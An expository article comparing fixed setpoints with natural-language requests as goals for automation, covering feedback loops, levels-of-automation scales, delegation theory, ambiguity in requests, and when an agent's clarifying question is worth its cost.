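# Natural-language instructions and fixed setpoints as goals for automation

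## What a setpoint is, and what a request in words is

A setpoint, also called a target, is the exact value of a measured quantity that a controller has to reach and hold. A pilot who wants the autopilot to fly at 10,000 feet turns a knob until the display shows 10,000. A newer way to give an automatic system a goal is to make a request in ordinary language, such as "Clean up the old customer files", to a language-model agent. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or access to a file system, and takes a series of actions to carry out the request. It has to work out what the person meant before any of its actions can count as right or wrong.

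Setpoints express human intentions too. Somebody chose 10,000 feet because of a clearance from air traffic control, the height of the terrain or the price of fuel. Setpoints and requests in words differ in who interprets the intention and in what anyone can check afterwards. A pilot turns the intention into a number and gives the autopilot only that number, whereas an agent does much of the conversion itself after receiving the request.

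### The feedback loop

A household thermostat is the simplest case. The owner sets the target temperature r to 20 °C, and a sensor measures the actual temperature y, say 18 °C. The device calculates the error, e = r − y, which here is 2 degrees. It might switch the heating on when e rises above half a degree and off when e falls below minus half a degree. As the room warms, the sensor takes a new reading and the device calculates the error again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each action becomes an input to the next.

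An autopilot's altitude hold works in the same way with a more graded action. Suppose that the aircraft is at 9,700 feet and the setpoint is 10,000, so that e is 300 feet. A basic control rule makes the rate of climb proportional to the error:

dy/dt = K · e

With K equal to 5 per minute, the aircraft begins climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and has slowed to 500 when 100 feet remain. If r stays fixed and the aircraft follows the command at once, the error shrinks exponentially as e(t) = e(0) · exp(−Kt). About 25 feet remain after half a minute and 2 feet after a minute. Real autopilots act through pitch and thrust and need extra terms for gusts and steady offsets, but in all of them the action depends on e and tends to reduce it.

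The setpoint and the measurement are both in feet, so the controller can subtract one from the other at every moment to work out whether it has succeeded and, if not, by how much it has missed and in which direction. Nobody has to judge the result. An engineer can also set an alarm on the difference, e, or plot it after the flight.

This self-check has limits. A barometric altimeter calculates height from air pressure, and if the crew has set the wrong reference pressure, y is off by roughly 27 feet per hectopascal of error near sea level. The autopilot will then hold the wrong height steadily, with e at zero. The entry can also be wrong. A pilot may dial 10,000 after a clearance to 11,000, or may dial a sensible number while the autopilot is in a different mode from the one the pilot has in mind, as probably happened before an airliner crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. A mode is the state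 of an automatic system that determines what an entered number refers to and which control rule is active. In each of these cases the loop works correctly on a bad input. But the clearance and the dialled altitude are both numbers in feet, so anyone who compares them will see the discrepancy.

### One request in words

Suppose an office manager types "clean up the old customer files" to an agent with access to the company's shared drive. The agent has to settle at least four things before it acts, though it may settle them without visible deliberation, by running one command rather than another.

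- Which files? "Old" can describe the files or the customers. On one reading the manager means documents that nobody has changed for years, including those of current customers. On the other, the manager means everything about people who are no longer customers, including a letter that arrived last month.
- How old? The request has no cut-off in it, and no indication of whether age runs from the day somebody created a file, last changed it or last opened it.
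- Delete or archive? "Clean up" covers both, and also covers removing duplicates or renaming files so that people can find them.
- What must the agent leave alone? Tax law may oblige the company to keep invoices for some years. A lawyer may need the file of a customer who is in dispute with the firm. The manager probably knows these things and did not think to type them.

The first of these can greatly change which files the agent touches, even when the words of the request stay the same. Suppose the drive holds 4,000 files, of which 1,200 have not changed in three years and 900 concern customers who have bought nothing in three years, with 500 files in both groups. An agent that goes by the age of the file will touch 700 files that are excluded under the other reading, and will miss 400 that are included under it.

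The example contains two kinds of gap. The double sense of "old" is an ambiguity, meaning that the request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different actions. The missing cut-off date is a case of underspecification, meaning that the request leaves out information needed to produce what the person wants. In practice the two overlap, and "clean up" could be either. As a rough test, a gap is an ambiguity if one could write it down as a choice between stated options, and underspecification if one could write it only as a blank to fill in. The manager also did not say in what order the agent should go through the folders, but the order would not change the outcome, so this omission does not fit the definition of underspecification.

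The work can also go wrong in two ways. Suppose the manager wanted the agent to archive the records of former customers. If the agent instead compresses every file unchanged for three years, verifies the copies and writes a tidy log, it has made an interpretation error, because it has carried out, however well, a reading of the request that the manager did not intend. If it identifies the former customers correctly but its script fails on file names with spaces and skips forty records, it has made an execution error, because it had the right goal but failed to achieve it. One run can contain both errors.

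Once the agent has decided that "old" means unchanged for three years and that "clean up" means archive, it has in effect given itself a setpoint of zero such files left in the folder. It can then use a feedback loop, archiving files and recounting until none are left. The agent can measure and close the gap between the state of the drive and its own reading of the request. It has no similar way to measure the gap between its reading and what the manager wanted, because that information is in the manager's head and in a few scattered facts about the company. A count of zero is therefore good evidence that the agent made no execution error, but almost no evidence about whether it made an interpretation error.

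Even without an instrument, the agent might find evidence of what the manager meant, such as a retention policy on the drive or a log of last year's clean-up. It might also ask the manager a clarifying question before or during the work. The manager can do much of the interpreting in advance, too. "Move every file in the folder 2015 to the archive drive" leaves about as little open as a dialled altitude does, and many requests fall between that sentence and the looser one. The difficulty therefore comes from how much of the conversion from intention to checkable goal the person has left undone, not from the use of words instead of numbers.

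### What the levels of automation rank

Research on automation has long had scales for describing how people and machines divide their work, and these might be expected to cover the interpretation of goals. Early writers assigned that task to people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a close partnership in which people "will set the goals", determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares for decisions.

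A level of automation is a rank on a scale of how much of a task the machine does or decides and how much the person does. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has been worded in several ways. In the version that *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018) reprints, the human does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers alternatives, with increasing guidance, and the human decides. At level 5 it suggests one alternative and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it decides, but the human can veto the decision before it takes effect. From level 7 upwards the computer decides and acts, and the levels differ mainly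 in what it has to report. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it also chooses whether to act at all.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by separating four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and proposing that each can have its own level of automation. A collision-warning display, for example, does most of the work of gathering and analysing information but leaves the decision and the action to the pilot. Both works rank automation by who gathers the information, who decides and who acts.

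The wording of the levels of automation suggests that they take the goal as already fixed. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, prints a short form of the scale in which the computer at level 2 suggests "alternative ways to do the task", which presupposes an agreed task. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines the level of automation by how people and machines divide up the portions of "any given task". The experiments reviewed in the report varied how a person and an automatic system divided the work towards common goals, and looked at the person's workload, awareness of the situation and performance. They did not examine whether the machine had the right goal.

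A computer-controlled arm from the MIT laboratory where Sheridan and Verplank worked shows the assumption in practice. It could take a nut off a bolt once an operator had put together a short program by pressing dedicated buttons. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. It repeated this until the resistance fell below a force the operator had set, which meant the nut was off. The operator had therefore turned a goal in words, "take the nut off", into a threshold on a force sensor before the arm moved.

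The claim needs two qualifications. First, a computer at level 10, which acts only "if it feels it should", helps decide which tasks are worth doing, and that comes close to helping decide goals. Second, the alternatives offered at levels 2 to 5 can be different readings of a request. An agent that offers the office manager a choice between deleting and archiving, recommends archiving and waits for approval is at level 5, and the manager's answer settles what "clean up" meant. But an agent that silently decides on archiving and offers a choice of two compression formats is also at level 5. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form: the scale allows for an unclear goal, but it gives the same rank to a system that has clarified the goal with the person and one that has not.

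According to the National Academies committee, critics also object that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed allocation of functions, and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The committee also reports replies from David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who research human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together. They argue that levels can change during operation and that designers have to allocate functions anyway. In the committee's account, neither side discusses how clear the goal is.

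The same committee describes a separate dimension that comes closer, the granularity of control, which is how specific a person's input to the system has to be. It runs from manual control, through programming with detailed parameters, to goal-based control, in which the person supplies only high-level goals. A thermostat and a language-model agent would be far apart on this dimension in the range of inputs they accept. But granularity concerns how much detail the system requires. A system that accepts short, high-level goals will accept both clear and unclear ones, and its granularity is the same in either case.

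In a text for HFES, the professional society for human factors, Sheridan recalls that specialists in the field used to receive their performance criteria ready-made or found them obvious. He predicts that they will now have to infer the criteria on the spot. He is writing about human professionals, but an agent given a loosely worded request is in much the same position.

### Scales for AI agents

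Newer scales are designed for systems that do take requests in words. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

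To make the levels comparable, they follow one agent, with the same model and tools, and one request through all five. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The request leaves open, for example, whether to cover wages, productivity or share prices, and in how much depth, and the levels differ largely in who decides such things. As an operator, the user plans the work, while the agent suggests search queries and avoids making choices that depend on the user's preferences. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan directly. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan, and the agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further. As an approver, the user sees the plan but isn't invited to comment on it. The agent picks the datasets itself and, before writing the report, asks the user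 to confirm a format it has already chosen. As an observer, the user receives a finished report and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

The scale of Feng and colleagues covers interpretation, which the 1978 scale does not, but only as a matter of how involved the user is. It does not rate the clarity of the request, so an agent at the top level has the same rank whether its instructions are exact or very vague. The worked example holds the request constant, so it cannot show what a clearer or vaguer one would change. The problem of unclear requests appears among the questions that Feng and colleagues leave to developers, such as how an agent can detect that a choice depends on the user's preferences. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also titled *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, still lists "When should an agent consult the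 user?" as an open question.

The approver level shows why that question matters. At this level, the agent turns to the user only when a failure, a missing password, or an action that needs a signature stops it from continuing alone. An ambiguity may not stop it, because an agent with two workable readings of "old" can pick either and carry on without an error. If the office manager requires approval for deletions, the agent will ask whether it may delete 1,200 files, and the manager may well agree without learning how the agent chose them.

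*OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark of 416 tasks in 15 desktop applications, uses another five-level scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The scale grades how agents and users share planning and execution, and the user's part includes providing the goal. The benchmark's second dimension is how widely an agent's skills transfer across everyday demands. Here too, a vague task and a precise one can receive the same grade.

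The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level reintroduces a fixed goal. An evaluator first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without a user's help, then increases the user's involvement until the agent reaches some threshold of accuracy. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for correct results, and somebody has to choose that standard before the agent starts. An agent could earn the top level on tasks whose meaning the benchmark's builders had already settled, but nobody has done this for the office manager's request.

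## What people hand over when they delegate to a machine

Delegating means handing over a task by stating some mix of goals, plans, limits and priorities, and leaving the rest to whoever does it, as when an office manager types "clean up the old customer files." Much of the theory about delegating to machines comes from Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher who worked mainly on unmanned aircraft. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) says that each unmanned aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control at least five aircraft.

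Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, argues that Sheridan's scale of levels of automation mostly describes authority, such as whether the machine needs approval before it acts, and has little to do with the content of the task. Miller adds two dimensions: how abstract the task is and how many resources come with it. On this account, an assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" is more autonomous than one who needs separate instructions about the flight, the booking site, the car and the hotel. The short instruction leaves more decisions to the assistant. Whether the assistant makes them as the traveller would depends on the form of the instruction and on what the two already know about each other.

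### Five forms of instruction

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five things that a supervisor can give a subordinate, human or machine. Each creates a different duty.

| What the supervisor states | What the subordinate has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible | Destroy a given airfield |
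| A plan: a series of actions | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible | Fly an airfield-denial mission |
| A negative constraint: an action or state to avoid | Avoid it if possible, and report if not | Do not fly through this valley |
| A stipulation: an action or state that the work must include | Include it if possible, and report if not | Use this staging point |
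| A policy: values for comparing outcomes | Obtain as much value as possible | Give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2 |

A supervisor can combine a plan and a goal in one instruction, and ordinary sentences often do so without marking which is which. Suppose a manager writes "move the 2015 folder to the archive drive to free up space", but the archive drive is another name for a folder on the same disk. If the plan takes priority, the agent should move the folder even though this frees no space. If the goal takes priority, the agent should find another way to free up space or report that it can't. The wording of the request doesn't make clear which should take priority.

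Policies are for situations that the supervisor cannot list in advance. Miller's example is a system that allocates bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander assigns an importance to each type of request, defined by who wants the information, where it is, where it has to go and what it is about. Weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when a reconnaissance task wants it from a particular satellite for a particular division. The system checks these statements from the most specific to the most general and applies the first one that fits. It can also combine the policies of several ranks. In one example, a superior's 0.5 overrides a commander's 0.9, and the system averages the 0.5 with 0.7 from the next rank up to get 0.6. The commander doesn't have to foresee individual requests but does have to put numbers on priorities, which many people would find harder than naming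 a goal.

### A shared book of plays

Playbook, the system that Miller and several colleagues built on these ideas, is named after the set of plays a football team learns beforehand so that its captain can start a complicated movement with two or three words. Playbook lets an operator give an automatic planner similarly brief instructions because both use the same model of tasks, arranged as a tree. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that delegation requires a shared model of this kind.

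In the version that Miller and colleagues described in 2002, the command "Ground Attack" expands into flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with the option of suppressing the enemy's air defences. A plan that includes suppression must use artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The model also determines which details the operator must supply. The operator must name the target, but the planner may choose the route.

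For the "Airfield Denial" mission, the operator supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who wants more control can go further down the tree and specify, for instance, whether the aircraft fly in formation. If the planner finds no workable plan, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, it reports this.

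A play lies between a setpoint, which needs no expansion, and a request in free language. Its name refers to a written structure that both sides can look up, with some blanks for the operator to fill in and some choices for the planner to make. When the request is in free language, the agent has to compose the expansion itself and may produce a different one next time. The three forms also overlap, since the commands at the bottom of Playbook's tree, such as "Achieve Speed X", are setpoints.

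When each command must have a defined expansion, operators have few commands to choose from. The prototype in *Delegation Architectures* offered three top-level missions, and its builders had not implemented a way to add more. An operator can also call the wrong play or misremember what a play includes. Miller acknowledged that the prototypes had not yet been rigorously tested with human operators. Parasuraman, Miller and others did test a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. But the rules of the game defined success, so the study is evidence about how efficiently people can hand over a clear goal and provides little evidence about what happens when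 the goal is unclear.

### Command languages for remote arms

People were looking for something between numbers and free-form speech before Playbook. The MIT arm that took a nut off a bolt ran on short programs of button presses. In the same period, the company Perceptronics developed a command language for underwater manipulators with US Navy funding. Chu, Crooks and Freedy (1980), in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*, wanted to avoid both programming an arm like a computer, which required long debugging and a predictable environment, and steering it by hand, which required constant attention.

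Their language let an operator type short sentences on a special keyboard and chain several commands into a single new one. The operator therefore defined what the new command stood for. The computer had no model of its surroundings, so the operator had to move the arm to a place before a command could refer to that place. Chained commands improved performance when the task consisted of separate steps with simple paths, and when visibility was poor.

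Chu and colleagues also cite a 1973 finding by William Ferrell that people performed manipulation tasks better with a constrained, artificial language than with free, English-like commands. Their explanation is that ordinary English may be the easiest way to describe the goal of a whole task, but people have trouble putting complicated positions and movements into words. Software that understood English better would not remove this difficulty, which arises while the person is still formulating the command.

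### Why requests leave things out

An ordinary request omits far more than a play does, usually for good reason. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observes that conversation is normally a joint effort with some common purpose. His cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what the purpose requires at that point. The maxims that follow from it include those of quantity, which call for as much information as the purpose requires and no more. In Grice's example, if one of two people mending a car needs four screws, the other should hand over four, rather than two or six.

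A listener who expects speakers to follow such maxims can infer what they leave unsaid. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, somebody asks "Could you close the door?", and the hearer recognises a request although the words form a question. If the manager gives no cut-off date for "old", a cooperative listener will also infer something from the omission, either that the exact date doesn't matter or that the manager thinks it is obvious. Adding detail has risks too, because, as Grice points out, hearers may look for a special point in surplus information. If the manager adds "don't touch the invoices", the agent may conclude that it can touch everything else.

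How much a speaker can safely omit depends on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how much effort common ground saves. In each of eight pairs of students, one student, the director, described twelve abstract figures so that a partner behind a screen could put them in the right order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One director first gave a long description of a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the last round said only "The ice skater". The error rate was only 2 per cent, so the short descriptions were good enough for these partners. A stranger who replaced the partner for the last round would have heard the same short descriptions without having taken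 part in the five rounds that established what they meant.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, observes that efficient instructions can't be exhaustive, and that at the extreme "instruction becomes programming". Whatever is left unsaid depends on what Miller calls a backplane, a background of shared rules, conventions and priorities. A football captain does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even if shooting them would help the play succeed. An agent, like a stranger, often lacks this background. Building it into machines is a very old problem, though parts of it exist. For example, some unmanned aircraft return to a set point when they lose the control signal.

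Language models learn a great deal of general background from their training text, so an agent probably does not need to be told that a company wants to keep its tax records. But it lacks local background, such as the fact that last year's clean-up meant archiving, or that a lawyer is working from one of the oldest folders. It will fill these gaps with assumptions that may be reasonable for most companies but wrong for this one. Given the same instruction, a person who has worked in the office for a year would fill them differently.

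In conversation, people notice many such failures quickly. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people try to establish that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The listener's next remark often shows whether they have. They quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. The misreading is obvious at once, and one more sentence corrects it. An agent may instead act on a misreading before it replies, for example by archiving 1,200 files.

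Typing adds to the problem because people who communicate through keyboards and screens cannot rely on tone of voice or a shared view of the room, and even a well-timed "okay" takes more effort. Clark and Brennan add that when changing speakers takes more effort, people try to do more in each turn. They were writing about exchanges between people, but people often work with agents this way too, with a long instruction followed by a long silence.

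When delegated work goes wrong, Miller suggests that the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate heard the instruction, understood its terms as the supervisor did, and was able to do the work. A difference over the terms would be an interpretation error, and a lack of ability would lead to an execution error. Miller also holds that a supervisor who misstates an intention cannot blame the subordinate for failing to notice, although noticing would be helpful. This is fair in Playbook, where the supervisor can look up what a command includes, but much less convincing for a free request, where the agent decides what to include.

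### Dijkstra's objection to natural language

If ordinary requests depend heavily on context, it may be a mistake to use them to instruct machines at all. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), is the best-known case for this view. It argues against the hope that people's lives would become easier if machines took over the burden of understanding them.

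Dijkstra first argues that changing an interface can increase the work on both sides, because communicating across it adds to the work they divide. He also argues that formal texts are useful because manipulating them requires obeying only a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense that is "almost impossible to avoid" in everyday language. In his view, what people call the naturalness of their native tongue comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He supports this with a brief history of mathematics, in which Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, and the modern civilised world could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others.

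The argument is partly right, as the customer files show. If the manager had to fill in a form with the fields "date of last order before", "folder" and "action", the date field would reject the word "old", and the manager would realize, before anything happened to the files, that the cutoff date was still undecided. The blanks in a play have the same effect. An English sentence has no empty field to show what is missing, so its writer can leave out the date without noticing.

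Formal notation offers less protection against a goal that is well formed but wrong. The form would accept 2024 from a manager who meant 2014, just as an autopilot accepts a wrong altitude. Dijkstra concedes that the machine behind a programming language is still "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions". High-level languages had turned many silly mistakes into error messages, but by no means all.

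Dijkstra also suspected that machines instructed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist and write working software from requests in plain English. But the argument that they are hard to use does not depend on how capable they are, because even an excellent agent receives a request with whatever gaps its writer overlooked.

### Goals that nobody can write formally

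The main reply to Dijkstra is that many goals have no known formal statement. A person who wants an agent to "make this report clearer" could instead specify exact conditions, such as an average sentence length below 18 words and no undefined abbreviations. A report could meet both conditions and be harder to follow than before, because the real problem was the order of the argument. To set an exact target, the person would first have to work out what was wrong with the report. That is much of the work they wanted to delegate, and exact conditions would not reduce it.

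*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, compares English with the formal languages used in automated planning, an older branch of AI. In these languages, users could specify a goal as a set of logical conditions that hold once the goal is achieved. The languages are precise, but they are less intuitive than English and can express less. Outside a closed problem, it may not be possible to specify the goal state in full. If an agent compiles a 100-page survey of research, for example, even checking whether the result meets the user's intention takes considerable effort.

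The reply works for clarity and for literature surveys, but not for every request. The manager could have specified the clean-up by date, folder and action, and spending two minutes on this might well have been less work than repairing a bad clean-up. Dijkstra's first argument still holds for such tasks. Many real requests have some parts that fit in a form and others that don't. For example, "make this report clearer, keep it under ten pages and don't change the figures" combines, in Miller's terms, a vague goal with an exact stipulation and an exact negative constraint.

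### What users now have to convey

Older voice assistants avoided much of this difficulty. Bansal and colleagues explain that the software matched a request such as "Set an alarm clock for 8 am tomorrow" to one of a limited number of built-in skills. Modern agents accept much broader requests and choose a long series of steps themselves. Bansal and colleagues write that users need to tell these agents what to achieve, which preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time.

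Misunderstanding the goal can spoil otherwise competent work. In an example invented by Bansal and colleagues, a user asks an agent to plan a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent plans a holiday instead, with scenic flights, guided tours and a resort far from the meeting. Bansal and colleagues also tried a real request, asking Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT for recent papers that cited a particular paper. Copilot returned links to the original paper, and ChatGPT found two citing papers, although there were a few hundred. They regard both responses as misunderstandings of the goal. That seems right for Copilot, but ChatGPT's answer alone doesn't show whether it misunderstood the request or understood it and searched badly, which would be an execution error.

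Preferences cover much of what Miller would express as constraints, stipulations and policies. They are difficult to state in full because users cannot list every harmful thing an agent might do, and an agent with many tools can reach a goal in ways its user never thought to exclude. Showing users what the system has inferred about them is a partial remedy. ChatGPT, for example, lets users see and delete facts it has stored about them. Both sides can then refer to the same background information, as they can with a play. Feedback about finished work has no counterpart among Miller's five forms, and it can be ambiguous. A traveller who complains that a holiday was too tiring may want fewer activities, or the same ones later in the day.

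An agent can sometimes use context to fill a gap in an instruction. Bansal and colleagues imagine a user who asks a research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that several authors may share. The agent could pick the Peter Clark who works in the user's field, or whom the user has cited before. That choice will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the user is exploring a new field. The agent could also ask which Peter Clark the user means, though a user who has to answer many such questions may soon find the agent a burden.

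## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Every clarifying question takes up some of the user's time, and the answer may change nothing. The standard way to decide whether to ask is to calculate the value of information, which decision theory defines as how much better the expected result becomes if the decision-maker learns a fact before acting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). An agent that follows it asks a question when the answer is worth more than the time it takes to ask and answer.

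### The simplest rule

Suppose that an agent's likeliest reading of a request is right with probability p. If the agent acts on this reading and it is wrong, the user loses L minutes of work. A question costs the user c minutes and always reveals the right reading. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)L, because the user loses L only when the reading is wrong. If it asks, the user loses c minutes and nothing else. So the agent should ask when

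(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose a question takes 5 minutes of the office manager's time, including the interruption, and misreading a clean-up instruction wastes 60. Asking then saves time on average whenever p is below 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should still ask, since a one-in-ten chance of losing an hour is an expected loss of 6 minutes. If somebody would have to spend 600 minutes restoring files from a backup, the threshold rises to about 0.99. If a wrong reading would waste less than 5 minutes, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is.

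The rule works only if p is realistic. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.95, but readings it holds with this confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time. It estimates that not asking will lose the manager 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, which is less than the 5 minutes a question takes, so it doesn't ask. The manager actually loses 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, to save 5. The opposite mistake wastes less time here. An agent that puts p at 0.70 when it is really 0.95 spends 5 minutes on a question to avoid an average loss of 3, wasting 2. An unnecessary question can never waste more than c, whereas omitting a necessary one can waste almost all of L.

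### Several possible actions

The simple rule compares asking with acting on the most likely reading, but another action may be safer. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that "clean up" means delete and a 20 per cent chance that it means archive. Wrongly deleting the files would lose 600 minutes. Wrongly archiving them would lose only 4, because the agent could still delete them later. Deleting at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes, far more than the 5 minutes a question takes, so under the simple rule the agent should ask. But archiving has an expected loss of only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 minutes. Even a perfect answer can't save more than that, so the agent should archive the files and tell the manager instead of asking.

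The general formula therefore starts from the best available action, whichever reading it belongs to. Let V be the expected value of that action, given what the agent knows. For a question q with possible answers y,

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(after y) − V(now)

To calculate a question's value of information (VoI), the agent finds the best action for each possible answer, averages the values of those actions weighted by each answer's probability, and subtracts the value of acting now. It asks the question with the highest VoI if that VoI exceeds c. If every answer would lead to the same action, the VoI is zero.

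*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language-model agents. The model assigns a probability to each intention on a list of possible ones. It then predicts the possible answers to each candidate question and works out how each answer would change those probabilities. The agent keeps asking until no question would be expected to help enough to justify asking it.

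One of their tests mixes two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals earns 1 point, and identifying one of 15 diseases from a real doctor-patient conversation earns 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, the agent using their method kept asking about a disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold can't suit both games because the agent should be more confident when more is at stake, just as 0.92 was too low once a mistake meant losing 600 minutes. Across all their tasks, which also included recommending flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

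The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In the guessing games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative, which always asked five questions. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The method asks only questions that it estimates will gain more points than they lose, so some of those estimates were probably too high. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a right answer was worth ten times as much.

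### Choosing what to ask

An agent usually has several questions it could ask. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) gives the example of someone asking a forum for help with a setting in Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply, because the person can probably answer it and the answer will probably help. Asking for the make of the wifi card would not help, because it has no bearing on the problem. Asking whether the person runs one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because the answer is likely to be "no", which would rule out very little.

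They rank questions by the expected value of perfect information, which they write as

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) · U(post + a)

where U measures how complete the post would be with the answer a added. A neural network learned both parts from about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question that a reader had asked and the author's answer. The formula does not subtract the value of the post as it stands. This leaves the ranking unchanged, because the same amount would come off every question, but it means that the score can identify the best question without showing whether it is worth asking. The exact ranking may not matter much anyway. When pairs of experts chose the best of ten questions, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other.

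*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) treats each question as an experiment and applies Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is log₂ N bits for N equally likely solutions, or 3 bits for eight. A yes-or-no question that splits eight solutions four and four leaves 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit whatever the answer. A question that separates one solution from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually leave seven. The best yes-or-no question is therefore the one that divides the solutions most evenly.

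In practice, the model generates a sample of solutions and some candidate questions, then selects the question that splits the sample most evenly. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat the solutions as equally likely because the model's preferences may differ from the user's. Questions with more possible answers could provide more information, but in the extreme case the user would have to read every solution to reply.

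Information gain differs from the value of information because it ignores what depends on the answer. Suppose the agent is equally unsure between two compression formats, and the manager would be happy with either. Asking about the format gains one bit but is worth nothing. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a lawyer still needs one of the folders, and that moving it would waste 600 minutes. Asking about the lawyer gains only 0.29 bits but saves 30 minutes on average. An agent that chose by information gain would ask about the format. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, but it covers the effort of answering and not the consequences of a mistake.

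The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which software computes how much each missing fact matters. Their measure is the worst loss the safest plan could suffer without the fact, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a useless plan. Like the value of information, it is zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, but it doesn't require probabilities.

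In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The first has to be back by 10:00, although the records say 11:40. This fact matters a great deal to an agent that knows only the records (0.353), but hardly at all to one that knows all the other missing facts (0.007). The reverse is true of a 25-minute limit on each ride, whose importance rises from 0 to 0.141 when the agent knows the other facts. An agent that values questions one at a time, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, would at first see no reason to ask about the limit. A fact about the second vehicle's return sounds just as important as the one about the first vehicle's, but never changes the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't, so a fact's importance only weakly influenced what they asked.

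### Why training can favour a silent guess

Training may discourage an agent from asking a question even when asking is better for the user. Suppose training awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a question. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and a question earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 5 per cent. The loss L does not affect this comparison, since a wrong answer scores the same as a question.

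In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response when answers are graded right or wrong and abstaining earns no credit. They note that asking for clarification earns no credit either. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. They focus mainly on facts, such as a person's birthday, and leave out misread requests, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. That error can't be identified from the question and answer alone. But the same reasoning applies to misread requests if the answer key accepts only one reading.

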